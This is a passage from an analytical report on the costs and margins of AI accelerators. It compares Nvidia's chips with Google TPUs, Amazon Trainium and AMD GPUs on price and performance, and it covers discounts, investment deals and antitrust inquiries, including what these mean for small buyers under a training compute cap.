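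We can still estimate a rough upper limit on the cost of one Rubin GPU. The Superchip's parts other than memory cost about $14,600. If that figure covers both GPUs, and we assume the CPU cost nothing, each GPU would cost $7,300 plus its HBM4, or about $12,200. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia plans to charge large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. The margin would then be at least 78%, similar to the B200's.

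That calculation uses a memory price of about $17 per gigabyte, which is already out of date. Sean reports a forecast equivalent to $24–44 per gigabyte for HBM4 in 2027. At those prices the same GPU would cost $14,200 to $20,000 to make, and its margin at a selling price of $55,000 would be 64–74%. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein expects $53 per gigabyte. That price would reduce the margin to 59% if Nvidia didn't charge more for the GPU.

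Morgan Stanley published a bill of materials of $7.8 million for a whole Vera Rubin rack. PC Gamer points out that this is what cloud companies pay, so it includes Nvidia's markup and is higher than Nvidia's own cost.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells detailed cost models of the Vera Rubin rack and Google's TPUs. Public specifications at least allow a comparison of memory costs. The MI455X, in AMD's MI400 series, has 432 gigabytes of HBM4 memory, according to AMD. Google's seventh-generation TPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, 96 for each of its two processor dies, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

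| Chip | Memory | Cost at $15 per gigabyte | Cost at $30 per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | $2,880 | $5,760 |
| Google Ironwood | 192 GB | $2,880 | $5,760 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | $4,320 | $8,640 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | $6,480 | $12,960 |

AMD offers 50% more memory per chip than Nvidia's Rubin. This is a selling point when memory is cheap, but at $30 per gigabyte the extra memory adds $4,300 to AMD's cost per chip, which is harder to absorb at its lower margin.

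### How far prices could fall

In cost models, a B200 costs a small fraction of its price to produce, even with generous allowances for error. At a gross margin of 50%, which would still have covered Nvidia's recent research spending, it would sell for about $12,800. If memory doubled in price, that price would rise to $20,200, so expensive memory could cancel a large part of what buyers might gain from stronger competition.

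A bill of materials contains no information about demand or what rivals offer, so it can't separate market power from scarcity. It also counts suppliers' profits as costs. The dies, memory and packaging in a B200 cost about $5,900, including waste. If half of that is profit for TSMC and the memory makers, the chip costs about $3,450 to produce. No buyer could expect to pay so little, since factories have to earn back what they cost to build, but the difference shows how much of the "cost" could change with market conditions.

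The figure of one half is a guess, and the memory makers' company-wide margins are a poor guide to what they earn on HBM. Finviz's *AI Gold Rush Lets Samsung Demand Premium For HBM4 Chips* cites an analyst's view that a price of $700 per stack could give Samsung an operating margin of 50–60%. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that HBM was about 40 percentage points less profitable than DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and personal computers. Makers sell HBM mostly on annual contracts, and its price had not caught up with the surge in other memory prices.

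Memory makers have a reason to raise HBM prices even if their production costs stay the same. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity, and each wafer used for HBM could have made ordinary memory, which is more profitable. If a training cap reduced HBM orders, memory makers could move some of those wafers back to ordinary memory, so HBM prices would fall a long way only if ordinary memory became cheaper too.

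## Price comparisons between Nvidia's chips and their rivals

Nvidia could sell its chips for much less and still cover its costs, but how much it can charge depends on the alternatives. Comparisons with rival chips show how much more a buyer pays to do the same computation on Nvidia hardware. The results depend heavily on whose price and performance figures are used.

### Peak performance per dollar

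Epoch AI estimates the performance per dollar of the accelerators sold in each quarter since 2023. It measures performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip therefore gets no extra credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. For all the chips sold in a quarter,

performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

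where i stands for each type of chip. For a single type, the units cancel and leave performance divided by price. The table shows the results for the last quarter of 2025, when an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, together with the prices from Epoch AI's sales data. The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips that Nvidia pairs with its own central processors, usually in racks of 72.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Price or cost per chip | Spending in the quarter |
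|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | $26,000 | $0.6bn |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $33,000–42,000 | $15.5bn |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $38,000–49,000 | $32.0bn |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $4,000 | $1.3bn |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $4,100 | $1.6bn |

Nvidia's chips accounted for 80% of the quarter's spending despite their lower scores. One reason is that only Google and Amazon could buy their chips at the prices Epoch AI uses. It uses the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips, but what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for theirs. Google and Amazon add their own margins when they rent the chips out.

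At the prices in the table, a TPU v6e offers about 3.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as a GB200. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU costs Broadcom $1,600–1,900 to make and that the Nvidia chip costs $6,400. If we put both chips on the same basis by using these production costs, the ratio falls to about 1.35, so most of the gap comes from margins. The TPU also has much less memory than the H100, which these ratios ignore.

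### What a TPU costs to own or rent

Google's newer TPU, Ironwood, is a closer match for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for each one, roughly a third of the price of a GB200. Total cost of ownership, usually given per hour, also includes the server, network, building and electricity that the chip needs over its life. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) estimates that an Ironwood costs Google about 44% less per hour than a GB200 and has a peak speed about 10% lower.

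An outside customer also pays Google's margin. Patel and colleagues estimate that renting an Ironwood costs up to 30% less than a GB200 and about 41% less than a GB300. If a GB200 costs $100 to own for some period, an Ironwood costs Google $56 and a renter at least $70 for the same period, so Google keeps at least $14, or 20% of the rent. Broadcom earns a gross margin of about 60% on the chip itself, according to Epoch AI, so Google's internal cost is also well above the cost of production.

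Some customers buy TPUs outright. Patel and colleagues value the first 400,000 Ironwood TPUs for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip. Estimates for Nvidia's GB200 racks range from $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, so Anthropic would pay 31% to 49% less per chip.

Those terms are for a very large customer. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found in 2025 that the older TPU v6e delivered a fifth of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues dispute the result because the test used immature software and Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, which they say no major customer pays. At the list price, about nine weeks' rent would equal the $4,100 that Google paid for the chip. A small government or company without a discount might save nothing by using a TPU.

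### Peak speed and useful work

No chip runs at its peak speed for long during training. Processors wait for data from memory and from each other, and the share of peak speed that goes into useful calculation is called utilization. It enters the cost directly:

cost per useful operation = hourly cost / (peak operations per hour × utilization).

Patel and colleagues assume that training on Nvidia's GPUs typically reaches 30% utilization. They calculate that Google would match the GB300's cost per useful operation with only 15% utilization on its Ironwood chips. Anthropic, which pays an estimated $1.60 per chip-hour, would need 19%.

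| Utilization on Ironwood | Google's cost, compared with a GB300 at 30% | Anthropic's cost, compared with a GB300 at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | equal | +27% |
| 19% | −21% | equal |
| 30% | −50% | −37% |
| 40% | −62% | −52% |

Patel and colleagues believe Anthropic can reach 40%. One of their reasons is that Nvidia and AMD advertise speeds that their chips can't sustain, because the chips slow down to limit power use. Even in tests designed for maximum throughput, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their advertised peak, Blackwell chips between 70% and 80%, and AMD's MI300 series between 50% and 70%. Google has had less reason to inflate its figures because it has mostly used TPUs itself.

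However, the 40% is only a forecast, and it is for a company that employs former Google compiler engineers. Outsiders cannot use Google's best internal tools. A less experienced team would save nothing compared with Nvidia's chips if it reached 19% on Ironwood, and would pay a quarter more if it reached 15%.

### Measured costs for inference

Most public tests that take price into account cover inference. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark runs open models on different chips and divides each chip's output in tokens (words or pieces of words) by its hourly cost of ownership. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) contains the first independent results for Ironwood, from tests using the Chinese model Qwen3.5.

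When each user received 100 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Google's Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Its advantage came mainly from price, since Nvidia's chips were faster over most of the range. The results imply that an Ironwood costs a company that buys one about $1.21 an hour, compared with $1.03 for Google and $1.73 for the owner of a B200.

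All of these tests used FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Blackwell chips can also calculate in FP4, which uses four bits and is faster but makes the model's answers somewhat worse. Ironwood has no hardware for FP4, so Nvidia keeps its lead in that format. Nvidia also led by about 30% across the middle of the range when a GB300 rack processed prompts on one group of chips and generated answers on another. Google splits the work this way internally but had not finished the version for outside customers.

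The choice of number format can greatly change a comparison. In March 2026, Nvidia said its GB300 rack was 35 times cheaper per token than its previous generation. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) notes that the comparison used FP4 on the new chips and FP8 on the old ones. AMD says its MI355X often equals or beats the GB300 rack when both run in the same mode.

The comparison also depends on the model's design. Ironwood multiplies numbers in blocks of 256 by 256, and smaller blocks leave part of the chip idle. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, can use at most half of the chip's capacity in one important step, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at most a quarter. Nvidia's chips work on smaller blocks and lose little speed on such models. Developers can avoid the problem by designing a model for TPUs, but those who adapt an existing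 one may have to write new low-level code first.

### AMD's chips on paper and in use

SemiAnalysis' *MI355X vs B300* lists AMD's MI355X at 1.12 times the peak FP8 speed of Nvidia's B300, with an ownership cost of $1.50 an hour against the B300's $2.26. Each operation therefore costs about 69% more on the B300 if both chips run at peak speed.

In use, the advantage varies greatly with the software. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed recorded sessions of an AI coding assistant on several models. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar until August 21, 2026, when software updates put the B200 ahead without any change in hardware. On Kimi K3, the MI355X beat even a GB300 rack when responses took 40 to 60 seconds, but only with AMD's own serving software. Most AI labs don't want to use that software in production, according to SemiAnalysis'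 *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

AMD did much worse on other models. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia's chips performed more than 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user when both companies' chips ran the same open-source software. On GLM 5.3, Nvidia was up to five times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* notes that Nvidia would still have been cheaper there if AMD had given its chips away, because the owner has to pay for electricity and a data center. These are the most extreme results in each comparison, and AMD did better at slower speeds. They show that a lower chip price can't make up for software that leaves most of the chip unused.

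AMD does best in *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), a comparison by the research firm Signal65. It found average rental prices in July of $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200. The AMD chip was 30% faster on one model, 27% faster on another and 14% slower on a third. It delivered 1.42 to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, depending on the model. A cloud provider that specializes in AMD's chips hosted the AMD tests, which may have improved AMD's results.

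Much of AMD's advantage in that study comes from rental prices. A B200 costs 66% more to rent than an MI355X, but only 15% more to own at the rates in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. At ownership costs, the MI355X would deliver about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar on the two models where it is faster, and would match the B200 on the third. The larger gap in rents suggests that cloud providers, as well as Nvidia, collect some of what users pay for Nvidia hardware. Small buyers who rent would then pay a higher premium than large companies that own their chips.

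### Training on rival chips

Training is harder to compare because few companies publish what a large run costs. The main public benchmark, MLPerf Training, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, not the system's price. AMD (2026) reports that in the June 2026 round, the MI355X came within 5% of the B200 when adapting an existing model, Llama 2 70B, and within 6% when training the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from scratch.

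If the MI355X takes 6% longer but costs $1.50 an hour instead of $1.73, the run costs 8% less for a company that owns the chips. At Signal65's rental prices, it costs 36% less. AMD therefore offers savings on these two jobs, but most of them depend on the rental market.

The evidence doesn't extend to the largest models. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Dive into AMD’s MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*, list only one other test that AMD entered, which involved training an image generator. AMD and Oracle ran that test on up to 512 GPUs, all from older generations than the MI355X. No competitor to Nvidia entered the test based on DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark As GB300 Pulls Ahead*. Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly in a large run, and a single-server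 result is weak evidence of how well they do it.

Google took a larger part in the November round, publishing ten results, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Google, 2026). Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that the company's chips won every test and that no other platform had results on all of them. Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast as the previous generation, so a rival must keep improving just to maintain its price advantage.

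Leading AI companies have trained their models on rival chips, which is stronger evidence than a benchmark that a developer can reach the frontier without relying on Nvidia. Google trained Gemini 3 and all earlier Gemini models entirely on TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs. Patel and colleagues considered Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 the best models in the world in November 2025, and say that TPUs and Trainium made up most of the infrastructure behind them.

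The evidence for Trainium comes mostly from who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had about a million Trainium2 chips running at two sites for Anthropic by the end of 2025. Anthropic probably wouldn't use so many if they didn't work, but the estimate doesn't measure how much useful computation it gets for its money. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic may not have chosen the chips on price and performance alone.

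### How much of the premium remains

Nvidia's premium shrinks as the comparison becomes more realistic. At Google's purchase price, a GB200 costs 3.3 times as much as a TPU v6e per peak operation. For a large renter, a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as Ironwood per useful operation if both chips have equal utilization. In the FP8 inference tests, the B200's cost per token ranged from slightly less than Ironwood's to 1.5 times as much. An owner training a small model pays about 9% more with Nvidia than with AMD, but Nvidia is much cheaper for some inference jobs.

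Nvidia can charge a modest premium over its rivals and still have a very large markup over cost. For the B200 to match Ironwood's cost of $0.181 per million tokens, its hourly cost would have to fall from $1.73 to $1.41, or by about $11,200 per chip over four years of continuous use, ignoring interest. If Nvidia cut the B200's price by that amount, from $35,000 to $23,800, its gross margin on the chip would fall from 82% to 73%, given a production cost of $6,400. Matching Ironwood's best result against the B200 would require cutting the price to about $14,700, which would leave a margin of 56%.

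Competition from TPUs limits what Nvidia can charge, but that limit is far above production cost because Broadcom and Google take margins of their own. They have little reason to undercut Nvidia by more than they need to win customers, especially while supply is short. If demand fell and they had chips to spare, they could afford to charge much less.

Small buyers benefit less from this competition because adapting software costs about the same for a small run as for a large one. Suppose a developer needs ten engineers for a year, at a total cost of $5 million, to move its training to TPUs. At the 37% saving that Anthropic would get with equal utilization, the switch would pay off only if the training would otherwise cost more than $13.5 million on Nvidia chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, at about $10 million, would be too small to justify switching, while one of 10²⁷ would save many times the cost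 of the engineers. Under a low training cap, a follower planning a single run might sensibly pay Nvidia's premium. Better public software would make switching cheaper, and Google planned to release its new TPU software as open source in October 2026.

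## Contracts, discounts and barriers to switching

An AI company that can credibly threaten to move its work to Google's TPUs gives Nvidia a reason to offer it better terms, even if it never installs a TPU. The two companies can keep those terms private, so the largest buyers may pay less than published prices suggest, even though Nvidia's reported gross margin has stayed close to 75%.

### How a discount can escape notice

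A discount for one customer hardly changes a chip maker's average margin. Suppose Nvidia's products cost $25 to make for every $100 of sales at full price. The table shows its gross margin if some customers get 30% off.

| Share of sales discounted by 30% | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | 75.0% |
| 10% | $97.00 | 74.2% |
| 25% | $92.50 | 73.0% |
| 50% | $85.00 | 70.6% |
| All | $70.00 | 64.3% |

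Nvidia's quarterly margin ranged from 72.4% to 75.0% between July 2025 and October 2026. A new 30% discount for one very large customer would fit within that range, but the same discount on half of all sales would have pushed the margin below it unless production costs had also fallen. The biggest cloud companies account for about half of sales ($49 billion in the quarter to July 2026), so they are unlikely to have all won new discounts of that size. Nvidia's accounts can't be used to detect any discounts it was already giving before mid-2025, because those are already included in the average margin.

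A vendor can also help a customer without affecting its own gross margin, for example by guaranteeing the customer's debts or buying the customer's shares.

### OpenAI's 30% saving

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia chips before deploying any TPUs. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* describes this as a discount OpenAI negotiated by threatening to switch. Patel and colleagues instead think the saving came from Nvidia investing in the leading AI companies to protect its position there rather than cutting prices, which would lower its gross margin and cause panic among investors.

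Two months earlier, Nvidia (2025) had announced a letter of intent with OpenAI, which planned to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use, or up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia earns about $25 billion per gigawatt with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, so the full investment would have returned 25% to 40% of what OpenAI paid for the hardware. A saving of 30% is therefore plausible if we count the entire investment as a rebate.

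But Nvidia would have received shares for its money. If OpenAI buys $100 of hardware and Nvidia pays $30 for OpenAI shares worth $30, OpenAI has paid full price and sold some stock to help finance the purchase. If the shares are worth only $20, the discount is $10. In general,

effective price = price paid − (investment − value of the shares).

OpenAI may also benefit from raising money more quickly than it could elsewhere, but that is worth much less than the full investment.

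Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI fell through. In December 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the companies still had no definitive agreement, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) relayed a report that the talks had broken down after some people inside Nvidia expressed concerns. Huang then told reporters that the plan was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). By late February, the companies had replaced it with a $30 billion investment in OpenAI's next funding round, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

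If OpenAI still bought all 10 gigawatts, Nvidia's $30 billion investment would come to $3 billion per gigawatt, an effective discount of 7.5% to 12% on the hardware if the shares were worthless, and less if they had value. Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped* reports that the round would value OpenAI at around $830 billion and that SoftBank and Amazon might also take part. If other investors paid the same price per share, it would be hard to argue that Nvidia overpaid by much. Amazon's participation would be weaker evidence of a fair price, however, because Amazon designs accelerators and may have its own commercial reasons to invest.

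The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI pays for chips. OpenAI may also have won an ordinary price cut, but it hasn't published its contracts. SemiAnalysis, which produced the estimate, has an interest in showing that TPUs were already hurting Nvidia. It sells research to investors, and its article advertises how early its clients learned of the rise in TPU orders. It also sells the cost model behind the estimate.

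### Why a vendor might prefer to buy shares

A price cut and an investment in the customer affect the seller's accounts very differently. If Nvidia cuts the price of a $100 system that costs $25 to make by 30%, its gross profit falls from $75 to $45 and its margin on the sale falls to 64%. If it charges $100 and buys $30 of the customer's shares, its reported margin is still 75%, and it has exchanged $30 of cash for an asset. If it overpays for the shares, US accounting rules generally require it to deduct the excess from revenue. But the fair value of a private company's shares is a matter of judgment, so a modest overpayment would be hard to prove.

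Price cuts also tend to spread. Once one cloud company learns that another has 30% off, it will ask for the same. An investment goes to a single customer, and the vendor can decline to repeat it. If the customer does well, the vendor may also profit from its shares. If an AI company fails, however, Nvidia loses both a customer and its investment. Critics also say that Nvidia is funding its own sales, a view that Patel and colleagues consider misplaced.

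AMD has offered OpenAI something closer to a true discount. In October 2025, the two companies announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and receive a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. For every $100 in AMD's share price, the full warrant is worth $16 billion, or about $2.7 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI pays almost nothing for the shares, so nearly all of their value reduces the real price of the chips. AMD has to give more away because its market position is weaker.

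According to Patel and colleagues, Google also invested heavily in Anthropic, a TPU customer, and accepted a 15% limit on its stake and no voting rights, partly to get TPUs used outside Google.

### The main rival deals

Several large AI companies that had threatened to order other chips have now done so. In the table below, the terms of Anthropic's first order come from Patel and colleagues. Its deliveries and the details of OpenAI's custom chip come from CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, an account of Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call. The details of Meta's agreement come from Tom's Hardware.

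| Buyer and supplier | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from Google and Broadcom | 400,000 Ironwood TPUs bought for about $10 billion, 600,000 rented for about $42 billion | Deliveries under way: 1 gigawatt in 2026, 5 gigawatts of a newer TPU planned for 2027 |
| OpenAI, from AMD | 6 gigawatts of GPUs, with a warrant for up to 160 million shares | Original schedule put the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 |
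| OpenAI, from Broadcom | Jalapeno, a custom chip for inference | Shipping, with 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 |
| Meta, from Google | Multiyear rental of an estimated 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027 | Full volume depends on initial tests |

Anthropic's rental comes to $70,000 per chip, which would pay for five years of continuous use at the $1.60 an hour that Patel and colleagues estimate. The chips Anthropic is buying cost little more than a third as much each, but it has to provide the building and electricity itself.

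The deal has grown since. Broadcom disclosed in April 2026 that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, and by September Broadcom planned to ship 5 gigawatts in 2027 and perhaps another 10 in 2028. But Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* notes that Anthropic's access to the capacity announced in April depends on its continued commercial success. Anthropic also needs help paying for the capacity. According to CRN, Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028, and closed a first $35 billion tranche of financing in June for Anthropic's current deployment.

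OpenAI's Jalapeno chip affects training only indirectly. Broadcom claims that the chip can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. If so, OpenAI could move inference to its own chips and either keep its Nvidia GPUs for training or buy fewer of them. Either choice would give it more bargaining power in its next negotiation with Nvidia. But Broadcom sells the chip, and its claim applies to a design made for OpenAI's own models.

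Google has also brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, as a second design partner to reduce what it pays Broadcom. Tom's Hardware cites a Bank of America analyst who estimates that this could lower the cost of each TPU by up to 30% compared with using Broadcom alone. Google may keep that saving while chips are scarce.

### Shipments and market share

Rivals are growing quickly without reducing Nvidia's sales. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to 800,000. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to that of 2 million H100s, because Google was moving to more powerful chips.

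Some forecasts of TPU shipments look too high. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives a projection of 4.3 million TPUs for 2026. You's estimate implies that Broadcom shipped about 485,000 in the second quarter. If it shipped as many in the first, it would need to ship about 2.5 million in the fourth to reach 4.3 million, more than three times its third-quarter total. MediaTek's version could make up only part of the difference unless it started in very large volumes.

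In the quarter that ended in early August, Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking more than tripled from a year earlier to $16.7 billion. Nvidia's total revenue doubled to $96.2 billion in nearly the same quarter, still almost six times Broadcom's AI revenue. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%. It also cites a forecast that custom-chip servers will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, with shipments of custom chips growing almost three times as fast as those of GPUs sold on the open market.

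At the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of the accelerators sold but 80% of the money spent on them, because its chips are more powerful and carry a higher markup. Its profits could therefore rise for years even as its share of units falls, especially while supply limits every chip maker's sales.

### What keeps buyers with Nvidia

Amazon designs its own accelerator but still buys Nvidia's. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that Amazon's cloud business would add 2 million Nvidia GPUs by about July 2028. This is probably partly because cloud companies rent chips to customers whose software already runs on Nvidia's.

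Most of that software depends on CUDA and on the open-source libraries that programmers have built around it over many years. Developers usually write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which translates their code into instructions for the chip. PyTorch works well on Nvidia's GPUs with little extra effort, but Google built its TPU software mainly around another framework, JAX. According to Patel and colleagues, some of Meta's researchers used PyTorch on TPUs between 2020 and 2023, but few others at Meta joined them and the company canceled the contracts.

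Google has since begun developing a version of PyTorch that runs directly on TPUs, mainly because Meta wanted to use TPUs without adopting JAX. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that this software was developing quickly. Smaller developers can also benefit from this work. But inference tools improved first, and in late 2025 Google had not released the code it uses to train a model across several pods, which are groups of up to 9,216 directly connected TPUs. A smaller developer with a large training run would have needed to write its own code or rely on Google's help.

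Networking makes it even harder to change suppliers. Nvidia sells processors, switches, network cards and cables along with its accelerators and earns a margin on all of them. Its latest racks connect 72 GPUs through a fast network called NVLink, and developers divide their models among chips to suit that layout. A company that changes accelerators usually has to replace the rest of the system and rework how it splits up training. Patel and colleagues consider Google's network the only real rival to NVLink.

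A rival also needs factory capacity. Nvidia's huge purchase commitments reserve memory and packaging years ahead, but they haven't shut out its largest competitors. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive as saying the company has secured enough supply for $115 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. A start-up with a good design but no such contracts would have much more trouble getting its chips made.

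Finally, Patel and colleagues argue that seven cloud companies in which Nvidia has invested, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, have a strong incentive to avoid TPUs and AMD's GPUs. A company that took rival chips might wait longer for Nvidia's newest ones, which would be expensive while rents are rising. Patel and colleagues don't cite a contract that forbids rival chips.

Google has found other hosts for its TPUs, such as the cloud company Fluidstack and former cryptocurrency miners that already have electricity. Data center leases typically last 15 years or more, while accelerators earn money for only four or five, so lenders worry that a small cloud company will be unable to pay its rent. Google promises to pay the rent if Fluidstack can't, which gets TPUs into more data centers but requires a company rich enough to take on the risk.

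### Competition inquiries

The US Justice Department began an antitrust investigation of Nvidia under President Biden and has continued it under President Trump. The investigation covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and its selling methods, including whether it pressured buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

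The most relevant question for chip prices is about tying, or making a customer buy one product to get another. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese-language account of Reuters' reporting, officials are asking whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of scarce chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on designs from the start-up Groq. If it did, those customers would have paid part of an accelerator's price through other purchases.

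The US Justice Department is also looking at how Nvidia acquires technology. Nvidia licensed Groq's designs for $20 billion and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the department wants to know whether Nvidia did this to avoid a merger review. In October 2026, the department was asking whether Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models, would give Nvidia control over how those models reach users. By late October, it had not challenged the purchase or made a "second request", the formal step that begins an in-depth review, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*.

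The wider investigation was still active in November. DoNews's *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (2026) relayed a report that there was no sign of criminal charges against Nvidia. In October, Nvidia declined to comment on the inquiry, but it says Hugging Face will continue to work with other chip makers and cloud providers. When the investigation made news in September 2024, Nvidia said that it wins on merit and that customers can choose what suits them best.

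Authorities elsewhere have reached different points:

- The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs among users, without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia had disclosed earlier that year that EU regulators had asked about its GPU sales and how it allocates supply.
- France's competition authority warned in June 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Stan reports that Nvidia still faced a French investigation in October 2026.
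- China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerns conditions that China attached to Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia said it complies with the law in all respects.

The Chinese case took place during a trade dispute with the United States over chips, so it may reflect politics as much as Nvidia's conduct. The European approval covered one small acquisition and didn't settle whether Nvidia abuses its position in accelerators.

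None of these inquiries is likely to lower chip prices soon. US law doesn't forbid high prices if a company gained and kept its market position lawfully. A ban on tying would help buyers who want cheaper networking equipment with Nvidia's accelerators, and might make it safer for cloud companies to offer rival chips. But such investigations often last years, and 鲍 points out that they don't necessarily lead to a lawsuit.

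### Can a small follower get the same terms?

The buyers with the best terms order in very large volumes and have a real alternative supplier. Anthropic trains and runs its models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, so each supplier knows it could lose work to the others. Few companies can afford to maintain software for three kinds of chip. Anthropic also advises Google on its software and future designs, which is one reason Patel and colleagues expect Google to charge it an unusually low price.

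Buying power is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By its count of chip imports, 72% of all AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and about 18% to the rest of the world.

A follower's order would be small in comparison. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 280,000 H100-hours, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 1,200 H100s for 100 days. A recent TPU has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, judging by You's figures, so fewer than 500 TPUs would be enough. Broadcom ships that many in about an hour and a half. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would need about 117,000 H100s, or 47,000 TPUs, which is enough to interest a vendor but still less than 5% of Anthropic's original order.

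Some followers have other things to offer a vendor. A promising start-up can sell it shares, and Nvidia has backed small developers such as Reflection AI, which makes open models. A government can offer land, electricity or a long contract but usually not shares, so a vendor that wants to protect its margin would have to help it in some way other than investing.

The form of a discount also determines whether anyone else benefits. If Nvidia cut its prices for cloud companies, competition could lead them to pass some of the saving on to small customers who rent chips. When Nvidia invests in OpenAI, only OpenAI gets the money. A follower gains from that investment only if it leads to more chip production, and the follower may lose if OpenAI uses the money to buy chips that others also want.

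Several followers could bargain as a group. Ten states that each planned a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could together order about 470,000 TPUs, more than Anthropic agreed to buy outright in its first order. They would have to choose the same hardware and share the cost of adapting software to it. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the ten states would need fewer than 5,000 TPUs in total, too few to give them much bargaining power.

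## What happened to prices when demand rose or fell

A follower too small to negotiate a discount will pay less only if prices fall for everyone. Demand for Nvidia's graphics cards has collapsed twice since 2018, and the price of renting its accelerators has fallen and risen again since 2023. These swings suggest how chip prices respond when buyers leave.

### Write-downs and price cuts

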